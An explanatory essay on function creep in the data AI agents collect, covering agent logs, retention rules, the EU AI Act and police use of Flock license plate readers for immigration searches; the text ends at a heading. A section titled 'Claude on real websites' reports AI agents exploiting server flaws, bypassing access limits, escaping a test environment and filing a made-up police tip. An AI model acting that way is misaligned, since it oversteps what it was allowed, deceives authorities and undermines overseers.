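# Function creep in the data that AI agents collect

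## What function creep is

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a data system's uses beyond its original purpose, in ways people could reasonably contest. A small case from San Mateo, California, shows why the term comes up around AI. In July 2026, staff at the robotaxi company Waymo called the police on two 15-year-olds after seeing them, through a car's cameras, drinking and firing toy guns, according to The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026).

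An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, in software or through a machine such as a car or robot. Robotaxis are agents, as are systems that browse the web, hold conversations or move about a home. All of them need to take in their surroundings, and the camera video, audio, location, screenshots and file contents they take in are their observation data. Companies store a good deal of this data, and people who had no part in the task, such as detectives, advertisers and the other side in a lawsuit, can then use it. Some of this reuse is beneficial. In Los Angeles, video from a Waymo car helped the police with a hit-and-run.

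### Koops's definition

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", but in *The concept of function creep*, the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) found that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a system that processes data.

The *proper activity* of a system is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to what it could do. *Function creep*, a Utrecht course note on digital ethics, gives the example of a hammer, which somebody could use to crush a skull but whose function is to hit nails. The proper activity of a data system is less obvious because somebody has to decide what it is, and usually the operator writes it down. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* lists several uses for the company's cabin cameras, including checking that cars are clean, spotting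 lost items, helping in emergencies and checking that riders follow in-car rules. Given that list, a call to the police about passengers who seemed to be firing a gun was at least partly foreseeable.

The baseline is harder to identify for general-purpose agents. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) asks what ChatGPT's intended purpose is, and separates its technical function, generating text from prompts, from the roles it takes on in use, such as "virtual therapist". Without a settled proper activity, there is no baseline against which to identify function creep. One option is to define the baseline by the task. Under the scheme in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent may use data only for what the user asked it to do, unless the user expressly agrees to more. This works tolerably well for users, but it does little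 for bystanders, people whom an agent records but who are not its users and agreed to nothing, because they never asked for a task.

A *transformative* change is a change of kind. A robotaxi company that doubles the number of cameras to avoid more collisions has a bigger system doing the same job, so that change isn't transformative. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes one that is, in American prescription-monitoring databases. They began as a healthcare tool for prescribers, then connected to pharmacy boards nationwide. State laws later expressly gave police access, and in many jurisdictions the databases now operate as criminal-investigation tools. The data stayed the same, but the people who could search it and the possible consequences for patients changed.

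The most awkward part of the definition is *imperceptible*. Koops lists slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness among the connotations of "creep", and *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes function creep as a system outgrowing its mandate without any explicit decision, which makes the process hard to detect or control. But legislators passed the prescription laws in public. The definition can cover such a case only if *imperceptible* refers to the size of the change and not to the individual step. Koops seems to mean this, because Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation by people's failure to sufficiently acknowledge that the change is transformative and therefore needs discussion.

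Some cases fall outside even that reading. Eurodac is a biometric database that the European Union set up to support its asylum policy. *Managing migration through data* (Jacob, 2025) describes how reforms in 2024 will extend it to a much wider range of people, including those irregularly present in the EU, so that authorities can watch irregular movements more closely. The EU did this openly, through legislation. Yet in an earlier dispute over the same database, Privacy International's *The EURODAC debate* treated function creep as authorities breaking the promises they made when they collected the data. This seems the better ground for complaint, because announcing a change does not undo the broken promise. An asylum seeker who gave fingerprints under one set of rules cannot take them back when the rules change. This is also a reason to prefer the wider sense of the term, in which the spread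 is gradual and open to objection but need not be hidden.

The last term, *contestable*, means that people have grounds to object to the new use and should have had the chance to do so, not that the new use is wrong. Koops says the label "function creep" calls for an overdue debate. Someone who applies the label therefore still has to make the case against the new use, which may turn out to be worth having.

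### Kornweitz's objection

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz argues that function creep is usually treated as an exception but is in fact the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems. For example, an employer can use a system that controls which workers may enter company grounds to track attendance, and during the Covid-19 pandemic could also use it to check for face masks. These uses are not malfunctions, since developers build such systems for reuse and advertise their flexibility. Kornweitz thinks that talk of exceptions offers false comfort by suggesting that designers are in control and need only fix occasional accidents. On this view, the idea of a system's original "purpose" is also suspect, because whoever holds power over the system defines it.

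The essay's most striking example is the World Food Programme, the United Nations food aid agency, which keeps biometric data that local partners collect from aid recipients in conflict areas. When the agency announced a partnership with Palantir, a data analytics company with close ties to the US government, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. The agency said Palantir had no access to the personal data. Kornweitz concludes that even a hypothetical use can put lives at risk. That is a fair point about trust, but it stretches "function creep" to cover a case in which nobody used the data differently, and claims about function creep are hard to test when the term is that broad.

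The rest of the objection is stronger, and the example of AI agents supports it. Many agents have agent memory, which keeps facts about a user from one session to the next. *PromptPET* (2026) points out that this memory depends on continuous profiling, that companies have repeatedly used such profiles for other purposes on earlier platforms, and that an agent performs better the more its user reveals. Users can therefore hardly protect themselves by saying less. Still, Koops's definition doesn't require function creep to be rare, so a change can be common and still be open to objection each time it happens. The two writers disagree mainly about what to do about function creep.

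Koops recommends that operators regularly assess what their system does and discuss the possible effects. Where creep has occurred, they should argue why the change fits the system's purpose or take measures to make it more acceptable. The Utrecht note goes a little further and recommends that a new function get a risk assessment of the same quality as the original one, ideally by an independent party. Two other law scholars, Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, want to build limits into the software, so that a police analytics system pauses when a use looks incompatible with its purpose and waits for a human to clear it. Kornweitz replies that a pause can itself hurt people, such as someone who needs the processing to get documents, and that faith in control by design is what lets creep happen.

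Kornweitz proposes looking for function creep to find out whom a system fails. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, repurposed a medical risk-scoring algorithm to examine it for bias. The algorithm used health costs as a stand-in for health needs, and so rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. The study reused the system outside its purpose and was plainly valuable. But looking for creep is a weak remedy, because it helps a regulator decide where to look but gives very little guidance on what to forbid. Kornweitz does not spell out a more practical consequence. If reuse is to be expected wherever somebody holds data, a panel that reviews each new use will always lag behind, and holding less data for a shorter time is the surer protection.

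### Breaches, court orders and new features

Secondary use is any use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, whether or not anyone minds. An agent log is the stored record of an agent's instructions, observations, actions and outputs, and an engineer who reads one to trace a billing fault is making secondary use of it. Function creep is narrower, but some writers blur the two. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, defines it as "the unintended use of data for another purpose". That definition would cover a single odd use that changed nothing about the system.

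Function creep differs from a data breach, in which someone gets the data without permission. Everyone involved in function creep may have permission to access the data, so better security does not prevent it. The same stored data can be subject to both, however. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical user with a calendar agent, a financial planning agent and a web-browsing agent, all from the same company. Each agent sees only the data suited to its job. The company could merge the three sets of data into a profile that the user never expected, and a single breach could expose all of it.

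A single court-ordered disclosure is secondary use, but it leaves the system's function unchanged. A robotaxi company that hands over ten minutes of video for one crash lawsuit runs the same service the next day, and the parties had a specific order they could object to. But if such orders arrived every week, and the company hired a team to answer them and began keeping footage longer because the police found it useful, supplying evidence would have become part of what the system does.

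A new feature that a company announces and users accept is ordinary innovation. For example, the maker of a home robot might offer to have it watch for falls, explain what video this needs and let owners refuse. But users may accept a feature without fully understanding it. In Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, doubted that robotaxi passengers fully learn how the company will use the data. Acceptance of this kind is weak evidence of consent, and bystanders have not accepted anything.

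### Two hard cases

Suppose a city's robotaxis film the streets to drive. A child goes missing, and the company searches one afternoon's footage from one district. The search is a secondary use of the footage, and it includes the faces of many bystanders. But the system works the same way the next day, so its proper activity has not changed. The search is therefore not function creep on Koops's definition, and few people would object to it anyway.

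Now suppose that the police search the same footage every day for people who drop litter or cross against the light. The cameras and the streets are the same, but the fleet has become a police patrol. This is a clear case of function creep. Hardly anyone would propose it outright, but it can happen gradually. The police ask for footage to find the missing child, then a missing adult, then to investigate a stabbing, a burglary and a stolen bicycle, and each request looks much like the one before. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes the same risk in a design for tracing AI agents in China back to the people behind them. An authority with the power to trace for serious crimes may extend it to administrative infractions, civil disputes and routine surveillance. Requiring legal process helps only while the list of admissible legal grounds stays short. The paper classes this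 as a governance risk that no technical protocol can solve, and relies instead on institutions that make creep detectable and reversible.

How often data is put to a use does not determine whether that use is function creep. In Austin, Texas, emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Remote assistants first try the car's speakers and look through its interior cameras. This use of the cameras is routine, but it falls under emergency help, which Waymo lists among their purposes. The San Mateo call started the same way, but the cabin video then became potential evidence, with a police spokesperson telling reporters that possible charges depended on what it showed.

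People can also object to a new use of data that was adopted openly. If a city council voted in public for the daily litter search, the strict definition might not count it as function creep, because the change would be plain to see. But someone who got a fine in the post would have the same grievance as if there had been no vote.

### Four routes to a new use

Data can reach a new use in four ways, and they differ in who decides.

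The holder of the data may start using it for a new purpose. For example, a company that kept agent logs to fix faults may start to train models on them or use them to target advertising. This route is the hardest for an outsider to notice because the data never leaves the company.

Voluntary disclosure happens when a data holder chooses to hand data over, for example to the police. Waymo did this in San Mateo when it gave the police the car's location. Acquisti notes that some laws already impose a duty to report or to protect on carriers like Waymo, and warns that companies could use such duties as a pretext for accumulating identifiable data with no particular purpose.

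Function creep can occur when the holder of data sells it. Lageson studied this in American criminal records, which courts and police create to process cases and which companies turn into background reports for employers and landlords. Interviews and a comparison of public and private records for 104 New Jersey residents revealed data that was wrong, misleading or impossible for people to know about. Many people gave up trying to correct it. A sale tends to separate the record from anyone who could correct it.

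The law may also compel a holder to hand over data in response to a warrant, subpoena or court order, which is called compelled disclosure. A warrant is a judge's authorisation for a search, which police in the United States generally obtain by showing probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A subpoena is a formal demand for records or testimony, and prosecutors and lawyers can often issue one without first persuading a judge. Michigan Public reported that Google, whose parent company also owns Waymo, received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in response to more than 80% of them.

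European law addresses function creep through purpose limitation, which requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The principle most restricts companies that want to reuse, give away or sell the data they hold. Kornweitz notes that it is not always clear which purposes are incompatible, and that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override the principle in the name of national security. One route to function creep can also lead to another. For example, a company that keeps its agent logs for a year to improve its models unintentionally creates a year of records that could be subpoenaed.

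## What an AI agent records and why the record is kept

The amount of information in a year of agent logs depends on what the agent records during each task. In a hypothetical example, Helen has a referral to a heart specialist, and she asks a browser agent, an AI agent that uses websites, to book the appointment for a day when her brother Paul can drive her. She gives it access to her calendar and email so that she doesn't have to look up the dates and the referral letter herself.

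Agents already do this kind of work. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives the example of finding an appointment at a DMV, the American office that issues driving licenses, and preparing the booking for the user to approve. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for August 2026 add the example of checking the cost of X-rays and blood tests through an insurer's website. Helen's booking might leave behind the following records.

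| Step | What enters the record | Who else appears |
|---|---|---|
| Helen types her request | Her words, the time, the medical specialty | Paul |
| The agent reads her calendar | Two weeks of entries, including a job interview and a counseling session | Colleagues, a recruiter, her counselor |
| It looks for the referral in her email | The search terms, the letter, other messages that match | Her family doctor, the people who wrote the other messages |
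| It checks her cover on the insurer's site | Screenshots of her policy and past claims | Her son, who is on the same policy |
| It compares clinics | Screenshots of each site, three possible slots | Doctors, patients who left reviews |
| Helen refuses two slots and approves the third | Her answers and reasons, the form that the agent filled in | The doctors she turned down |
| The agent finishes | A timed list of its actions, and a new memory such as "Paul drives Helen to appointments" | Paul again |

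More than eight people other than Helen appear in the record, and all of them are bystanders.

Designers do keep some information out of the record. In OpenAI's cloud browser, Helen would type her insurer's password into a secure form that the model cannot see, and OpenAI does not store it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an earlier product that took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. These measures protect the password but not the claims history on the page that opens after she logs in. The cloud browser also stays signed in until the session expires, so the agent could return to the insurer's site for a later task without Helen signing in again.

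The list of actions includes more than the actions themselves. Kainan and Hershman (2026) explain in *Agentic process evidence* that the software that runs a modern agent records the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its replies and every use of a tool, with the input and the result. When Helen's agent searches her email, the result is the text of the referral letter, so a copy would remain in the log even if she deleted the email.

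Some records are kept even when the agent has no task. Computer History, which OpenAI released for Mac computers in August 2026, logs what the user does so that ChatGPT can recall it later. *Dear diary*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, reports that the feature reads on-screen text, clicks and typing, and that two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 logged events. It takes no screenshots and records no sound. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* notes that the feature is off by default, and advises users to pause it for sensitive communications unless the people involved have agreed. Kaspersky's analysis implies that if Paul sent Helen a self-deleting message and she forgot to pause the feature, her Mac could still keep a summary of it.

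### A robot in the same house

Suppose Helen also owns a home robot and sends it to fetch the letter from the kitchen table. A browser agent can work from occasional screenshots because most web pages stay still while the model decides what to click. A robot moving at a walking pace of 1.4 meters per second would travel seven meters, more than the length of most kitchens, between pictures taken five seconds apart. It therefore needs continuous video to notice a child stepping into its path. It also needs depth readings, which give the distance to each surface in view, to judge whether it can pass a chair or grip a sheet of paper, and sound to hear someone shout "stop".

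The errand takes about a minute, during which the robot's cameras film Paul on the sofa and the pill packets beside the letter, its depth readings produce a measured plan of the rooms, and its microphones pick up a conversation next door. People appear in the robot's log because they were at home, whereas those in Helen's browser log had some dealing with her or with a site the agent visited.

The robot doesn't have to store everything it senses, though. To avoid the chair, it needs only the last few seconds of video and a map, and its maker could have it overwrite the rest. The reason to keep more is to find out what happened when something goes wrong. If the robot knocks over a kettle, a recording of the moments before is the best way to tell whether the cameras missed the kettle or the planning software misjudged the distance.

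### What the records reveal

Anyone who reads Helen's log learns that she has a heart problem. Other facts have to be inferred. OpenAI published sample memories that its Atlas browser, since retired, might form from a user's browsing. In one, the user regularly visits two specialty tea sites, a habit that no single page states and that the software infers from repeated visits. The same method, applied to a job interview in Helen's calendar and a question about whether her insurance would continue if she left work, would suggest that she is about to resign.

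According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the company designed filters to keep medical records, financial information and government ID numbers out of its summaries of web pages. Such a filter would probably stop "Helen has an irregular heartbeat". It might let through "Helen uses Northgate Clinic and Paul drives her home", which contains no diagnosis, but anyone who knows that Northgate treats only heart patients could infer that Helen is one.

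Refusals are informative too. An ordinary booking site records the appointment that Helen takes, but an agent's log can also hold the ones she turned down, often with her reason, since she has to tell the agent why it should keep looking. Suppose the agent offers an appointment tomorrow for an extra $60 and another in two weeks that her insurance covers in full. If she picks the later one, either the shorter wait is worth less than $60 to her or she cannot spare the money, and a lender might want to know which. If she refuses every Thursday for months, she probably has a regular commitment on Thursdays. Privacy settings can also reveal private information. Kaspersky sensibly advises Computer History users to exclude every app they use for private conversations or finance, but the resulting list shows which apps those are.

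Such guesses are easy to get wrong. Helen may avoid Thursdays because a street market makes parking difficult. While the log exists, somebody can check the guess against what she said. If an agent has saved the guess as a memory and the company has deleted the log, only the guess remains.

### Why companies keep them

Companies have good reasons to keep much of this material, but the reasons call for different amounts of it.

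An agent needs fairly little data to resume a task. A job in OpenAI's cloud browser can continue after the user closes the computer, and it pauses when it needs a sign-in or a confirmation. If the clinic's site requires a security code while Helen is asleep, a short note of the slot the agent had chosen would be enough for it to resume in the morning, and the screenshots of her claims could be deleted.

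Fixing errors requires a more detailed record, because the cause may be one misread screenshot. If the agent books the wrong clinic, an engineer cannot rely on running the task again to find out why, since, as Kainan and Hershman point out, the same request can take a different path on the next run. The original record is then the best account of what happened.

Investigators of misuse need records from many users. Someone might use agents to book a clinic's open appointments and resell them, and each booking would look innocent by itself. For agent mode, the ChatGPT feature that came before the cloud browser, OpenAI said authorized staff and contractors might open a user's content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle legal matters, or improve the models unless the user had opted out. Since OpenAI announced these uses, it would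 be hard to call them function creep under Koops's definition. But "legal matters" is a broad category that can include demands from outside the company.

Records can also prove what an agent did. If the clinic charges Helen for missing an appointment that she says she never made, the list of actions may settle the dispute. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose stronger proof for agents that write code. In their design, a signed statement ties each agent session to the change it produced and names an accountable person. They have not reported putting the design into operation. Editing the statement would invalidate the signature, but the signature would not stop someone from deleting the record or show that the record was complete or true.

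In practice, the proof of what an agent did may be missing or held by someone else. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, notes that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output when the important event was an earlier tool call, and that another company may control the log of that call. In OpenAI's agent mode, the compliance logs available to employers included the conversations but left out the agent's individual actions, such as its clicks.

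### How long the records last

Many published retention periods start when the user deletes something, which makes them easy to misread. In agent mode, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, the company kept chats, browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted them, and promised to remove them from its systems within 90 days of that deletion. OpenAI handles website information from the cloud browser according to the user's general ChatGPT data settings, and its guide to the browser sets no separate period for screenshots. Under the current rule in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company removes chats within 30 days after the user deletes them, except those it must keep for security or legal reasons and those it has already separated from the user's account.

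Suppose Helen books on March 1 and deletes the chat on September 1. OpenAI could hold it until October 1 under the 30-day rule, seven months after the booking, or until November 30 under the old 90-day rule. If she never deletes it, neither period begins. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat, which stays out of her history, for up to 30 days, and that limit applies even if she does nothing.

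Deleting the chat does not delete a file that Helen saved separately, which stays in her ChatGPT library, or the cloud browser's cookies, which she has to clear in another menu. People who used Atlas, a browser that no longer exists, have a similar problem. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns that deleting ChatGPT chats does not delete the browser's memories, and that users should not assume that uninstalling it does either.

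Employers also have limited control. OpenAI's business plans save chats indefinitely by default. Owners of an Enterprise workspace can set a shorter period, but OpenAI says it must be at least 90 days. Other companies keep chats for different periods, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps them for up to five years if users let it train on them.

Computer History has a much shorter limit. MacStories reports that OpenAI says it deletes the event files after 48 hours. But during that time ChatGPT turns the events into written summaries, which the limit doesn't cover. IT Brief Australia explains that these stay on the computer until the user deletes them, so they can last for years. Kaspersky adds that they are plain text files that any app on the Mac can read. When ChatGPT uses a summary in a conversation, OpenAI also stores it on its servers under the rules for ordinary chats.

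Other OpenAI products have also deleted source material and kept what was drawn from it. For users who turned on browser memories in Atlas, the company deleted page contents immediately after summarizing them and the summaries within seven days, but kept the memories. Its Meetings plugin saves the notes it writes and then deletes the audio. This protects people, since nobody can later search the audio for a voice. However, the material that remains is also the easiest for a stranger to use, because nobody has to listen to a whole recording to find the important part.

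### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks, monitor the system once it is on the market, and check how it runs.

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Each must keep only the logs it controls, and other law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period. An agent may combine one company's model with another's tools, so several companies could each hold part of a single task's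 log for six months.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

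Even in the EU, Helen's booking agent would probably not count as high-risk, because arranging an appointment is not one of the listed uses. The Act therefore gives no reason for a company to keep a log like hers. It also requires less than many agents record. Even for systems that identify people by their faces at a distance, the minimum log under Article 12 covers only the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. Kainan and Hershman want a session log "as complete as the harness can make it", the harness being the software that runs the agent. A company could follow the Act without keeping a screenshot of Helen's insurance claims, but it could also keep one for ten years without breaking these three articles, because they set only minimums.

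### Claude on real websites

The strongest reason to keep detailed logs is that agents sometimes misbehave. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described four kinds of behavior by Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House and every agency involved.

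The model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide. It wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The police had nobody to call back and little evidence that the witness did not exist, but Anthropic had a record of the model's side of the exchange. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Their complaint was reasonable, but the delay is also an argument against deleting records quickly, because Anthropic might never have found the tip if it had deleted its test records after 30 days.

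Rare incidents also make it hard to keep only a sample. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, in which it found three incidents. By September the company had scanned 481 million transcripts and found four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A random one-percent sample would very probably have missed all of them.

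Anthropic also edited a transcript from one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then tested Claude Mythos 5 on the new version. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic then published the transcript for other researchers. This secondary use of an agent log was valuable because it tested the explanation that the model had merely been misled about whether it was in a simulation.

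It is less clear how far this argument extends to customers. The October report covered Anthropic's own tests and internal use, where no customer like Helen had given an agent her calendar. Anthropic could also reduce the risk at its source, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Companies can monitor customers' agents as they work instead of storing everything. OpenAI's September 2026 release notes describe monitoring that looks for agents that may have misread their instructions and can pause the conversation for the user to review. But live monitoring finds only what somebody thought to look for in advance. Anthropic's July review began with a question that another company's accident raised after many of the runs had ended.

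Jenkins and colleagues call this conflict a paradox of traceability. A medical agent that could make a catastrophic error has to be open to audit, but the audit trail may contain intimate facts about patients. The researchers also ask what happens when other people with access to the data repurpose it. This is a practical concern because a company that can search millions of transcripts for signs of a break-in can use the same tools to search for a name, a clinic or a street.

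Jenkins and colleagues suggest separate retention rules for routine data and for evidence of incidents. This would help, but someone has to sort the records before the routine ones expire, and an incident may not be noticed by then. The false homicide tip went unnoticed for two months, and Helen's booking would look routine until the clinic sent her a bill.

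## License plate readers: from stolen cars to immigration searches

License plate readers are roadside cameras that photograph every passing car and turn its plate number into text. Companies sold them to American towns mainly as a way to catch car thieves and find missing people. Police now also use them to look for immigrants on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. This case of function creep is unusually easy to follow because the largest supplier logs every search and some police departments have released their logs under public-records laws.

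License plate readers were first developed in the United Kingdom in the mid-1970s to aid terrorism investigations, not to find stolen cars, according to *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center (Seets, 2026).

### From the camera to the shared database

The leading supplier, Flock Safety, was founded in 2017 and now has more than 100,000 cameras in the United States. Suppose Paul passes one while driving Helen to her heart appointment. The camera photographs the car, and software stores the plate number, color and make as text. The software can also identify a roof rack, a bumper sticker or a broken window, according to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights.

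The system then compares the plate with hotlists, which are lists of vehicles that the police want to find. Many agencies use the FBI's hotlists, such as "Stolen Vehicle" and "Missing Person". One list used across the country targets immigrants on ICE's behalf, according to *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. If Paul's plate is on a list, the police can get an alert as he drives by.

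The system keeps the reading even if Paul's plate isn't on any list. An officer can enter the plate later and see where the car has been over days or weeks. The software also reportedly finds vehicles that repeatedly visit a place or often appear near each other. A few weeks of readings might show Paul's car outside Northgate Clinic every Tuesday morning.

Each town has its own camera network and chooses whether to share it with particular agencies, agencies within a certain distance, its whole state or the whole country. That choice can affect what the town's own police may search. Conor Healy of the research firm IPVM told Central Current, a news site in Syracuse, New York, that Flock's sharing agreements are reciprocal. The Syracuse police may therefore have opened their data to nearly 6,000 agencies in return for searching theirs. Reciprocal sharing gives a department a strong reason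 to share widely, even if it has no interest in immigration.

Businesses, school districts and housing authorities also own cameras. Police in Yakima, Washington, could search the cameras at 92 Lowe's hardware stores, some of them in other states. Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, planned to link with Flock but cancelled the plan.

### One search, thousands of networks

Searching the shared database takes an officer about the same effort however many camera networks the search covers. *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* (Koebler, 2025), published by the technology news site 404 Media, reports that the Dallas police ran a series of searches on March 6, 2025, covering 77,771 devices in 6,674 networks. The police gave the reason as "ICE+ERO", where ERO is ICE's deportation section. Phoning the owner of each network for five minutes would have taken one officer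 about 556 hours, or 14 working weeks. Some owners would have refused, and others would have asked what the search was for.

Pooling the data makes other new uses just as easy. In May 2025 a user at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman nationwide and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The search included cameras in Yakima and Prosser, Washington, where state law protects abortion as a fundamental right.

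ICE was interested in plate data before these searches. Stanley (2025), in *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, recalls that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where Stanley works, had documented ICE's use of a system run by Flock's competitor Motorola in 2019. With Flock, ICE doesn't need its own system because it can ask a local officer to search.

### What the logs contain

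Flock requires officers to type a reason for each search, and it gives every customer a monthly report of outside searches of that customer's cameras. Researchers who asked to remain anonymous obtained the report for Danville, Illinois, covering June 1, 2024 to May 5, 2025, through a public-records request and shared it with 404 Media. They filtered the searches for immigration-related words and found more than 4,000. Suncoast Searchlight's *How we analyzed the Flock license plate reader data* (2025) puts the total at more than 4 million, so roughly one search in a thousand matched. All the searches that gave "immigration" as the reason came after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

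Some of the 4,000 searches probably had nothing to do with immigration. Many listed Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE that also investigates ordinary crimes. The Missouri State Highway Patrol said that a search it had labeled "immigration" concerned a traffic stop with signs of human trafficking. Others were clearly favors, such as a search that police in Glencoe, Illinois, described as an informal request from Homeland Security Investigations about a criminal matter.

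The University of Washington researchers asked 48 Washington agencies for audit reports and sharing settings, and reviewed records from 35. At least eight agencies had shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized it, which the researchers call back-door access. They call it a "side door" when a local officer makes a search on a federal agency's behalf. For example, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office twice gave the reason "ICE" for searches of 89 networks. The researchers think these searches almost certainly broke state law.

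It is unclear how the Border Patrol gained back-door access. Flock had run a pilot program with the Border Patrol's parent agency without disclosing it, and later admitted that it had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information" about federal access. But some departments may have granted access themselves by ticking a box for national searches, and the records did not show which ones had. Flock Safety's *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) alleged "many mischaracterizations and factual errors" in the study and said that the researchers had never contacted the company.

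Three agencies had no immigration-related searches in their logs, and the researchers suggest this was because those agencies shared data only within Washington. The appendix casts doubt on that explanation. One of the three, the Kittitas County Sheriff's Office, had out-of-state organizations in its sharing report, and its log covered only July 2025. A town's settings were also a poor guide to who was using its data. Renton's sharing report listed no out-of-state organizations, yet the Border Patrol searched its cameras. The report also named 91 organizations whose cameras Renton's officers could search, but some of their searches covered as many as 6,511 networks.

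School cameras are part of the same national database. *Local Police Aid ICE by Tapping School Cameras Amid Trump’s Immigration Crackdown* (Keierleber) reported on a month of audit logs from Texas school districts, which held hundreds of thousands of entries. Police departments across the country had repeatedly searched the districts' cameras while helping immigration agents. Their searches of the database included the school cameras, so an officer would not have had to single out a school.

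*Florida police ramp up use of Flock license plate readers for ICE* (2026), published by the campaign site Ban the Cams, reports that immigration searches by agencies on Florida's Treasure Coast, on the Atlantic shore, rose from zero in early 2025 to 216 in the first quarter of 2026. The figures come from a USA Today report, and the agencies had said that they played no active role in immigration enforcement. State troopers, however, made more than 250 immigration-related searches between March 13 and May 5, 2025, according to Suncoast Searchlight, with a peak around a sweep that led to more than 1,100 arrests. Fewer than 10 of the 100 or more Florida agencies that used Flock appeared to have run such searches at that time. The Treasure Coast figures suggest that the practice later spread from the highway patrol to local forces.

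### Vague reasons

A log entry contains whatever the officer typed as the reason. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* that Chad Marlow of the ACLU has seen "investigation", "hehehe" and "LOL". A keyword count misses these entries, so the 4,000 searches in Danville's log could be most of the immigration searches or a small part of them. Once officers know that reporters are looking for "ICE", a drop in the count could mean that officers are making fewer immigration searches or typing something else.

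In New York, *Flock Favors*, an August 2026 report by the privacy group S.T.O.P. and the civil rights organization LatinoJustice PRLDEF, documents searches that police in Nassau County, Beacon, Glen Cove and Cheektowaga explicitly ran for ICE. Some were marked "Immigration (civil/administrative)" and targeted drivers suspected of no crime. The report also found patterns in searches by the State Police, the New York State Intelligence Center and the police in Lancaster which suggest that generic labels hid more such searches.

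Audit reports include the plate, the agency and the time of each search, so readers can use them to check the reasons officers give. If a local officer types "investigation" and the Border Patrol searches for the same plate that afternoon, the stated reason looks doubtful. The match doesn't prove the reason false, since both agencies might be after the same drug smuggler.

Audit logs make repeated misuse easier to spot than a single improper search. Reporters at the newspaper TCPalm noticed odd patterns in a Florida sheriff's audit data, and a deputy was later arrested, accused of searching 300 times for a woman the deputy wanted to date, according to the Institute for Justice, a legal group that keeps a database of misuse. That many searches look suspicious whatever reason the officer gives, but a single search for an immigrant's car does not.

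The reports also give the terms of a search but not its results, so they don't show whether an officer found the car or passed its location to anyone. Flock's filters can block searches for prohibited purposes, but a blocked search leaves no entry in the log of the cameras it would have reached, so a town cannot count the attempts. A report exists only if someone runs it. The city of Sedro-Woolley, Washington, told the university researchers that it had no audit records because it had never generated any.

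### Flock's reply and the crimes solved

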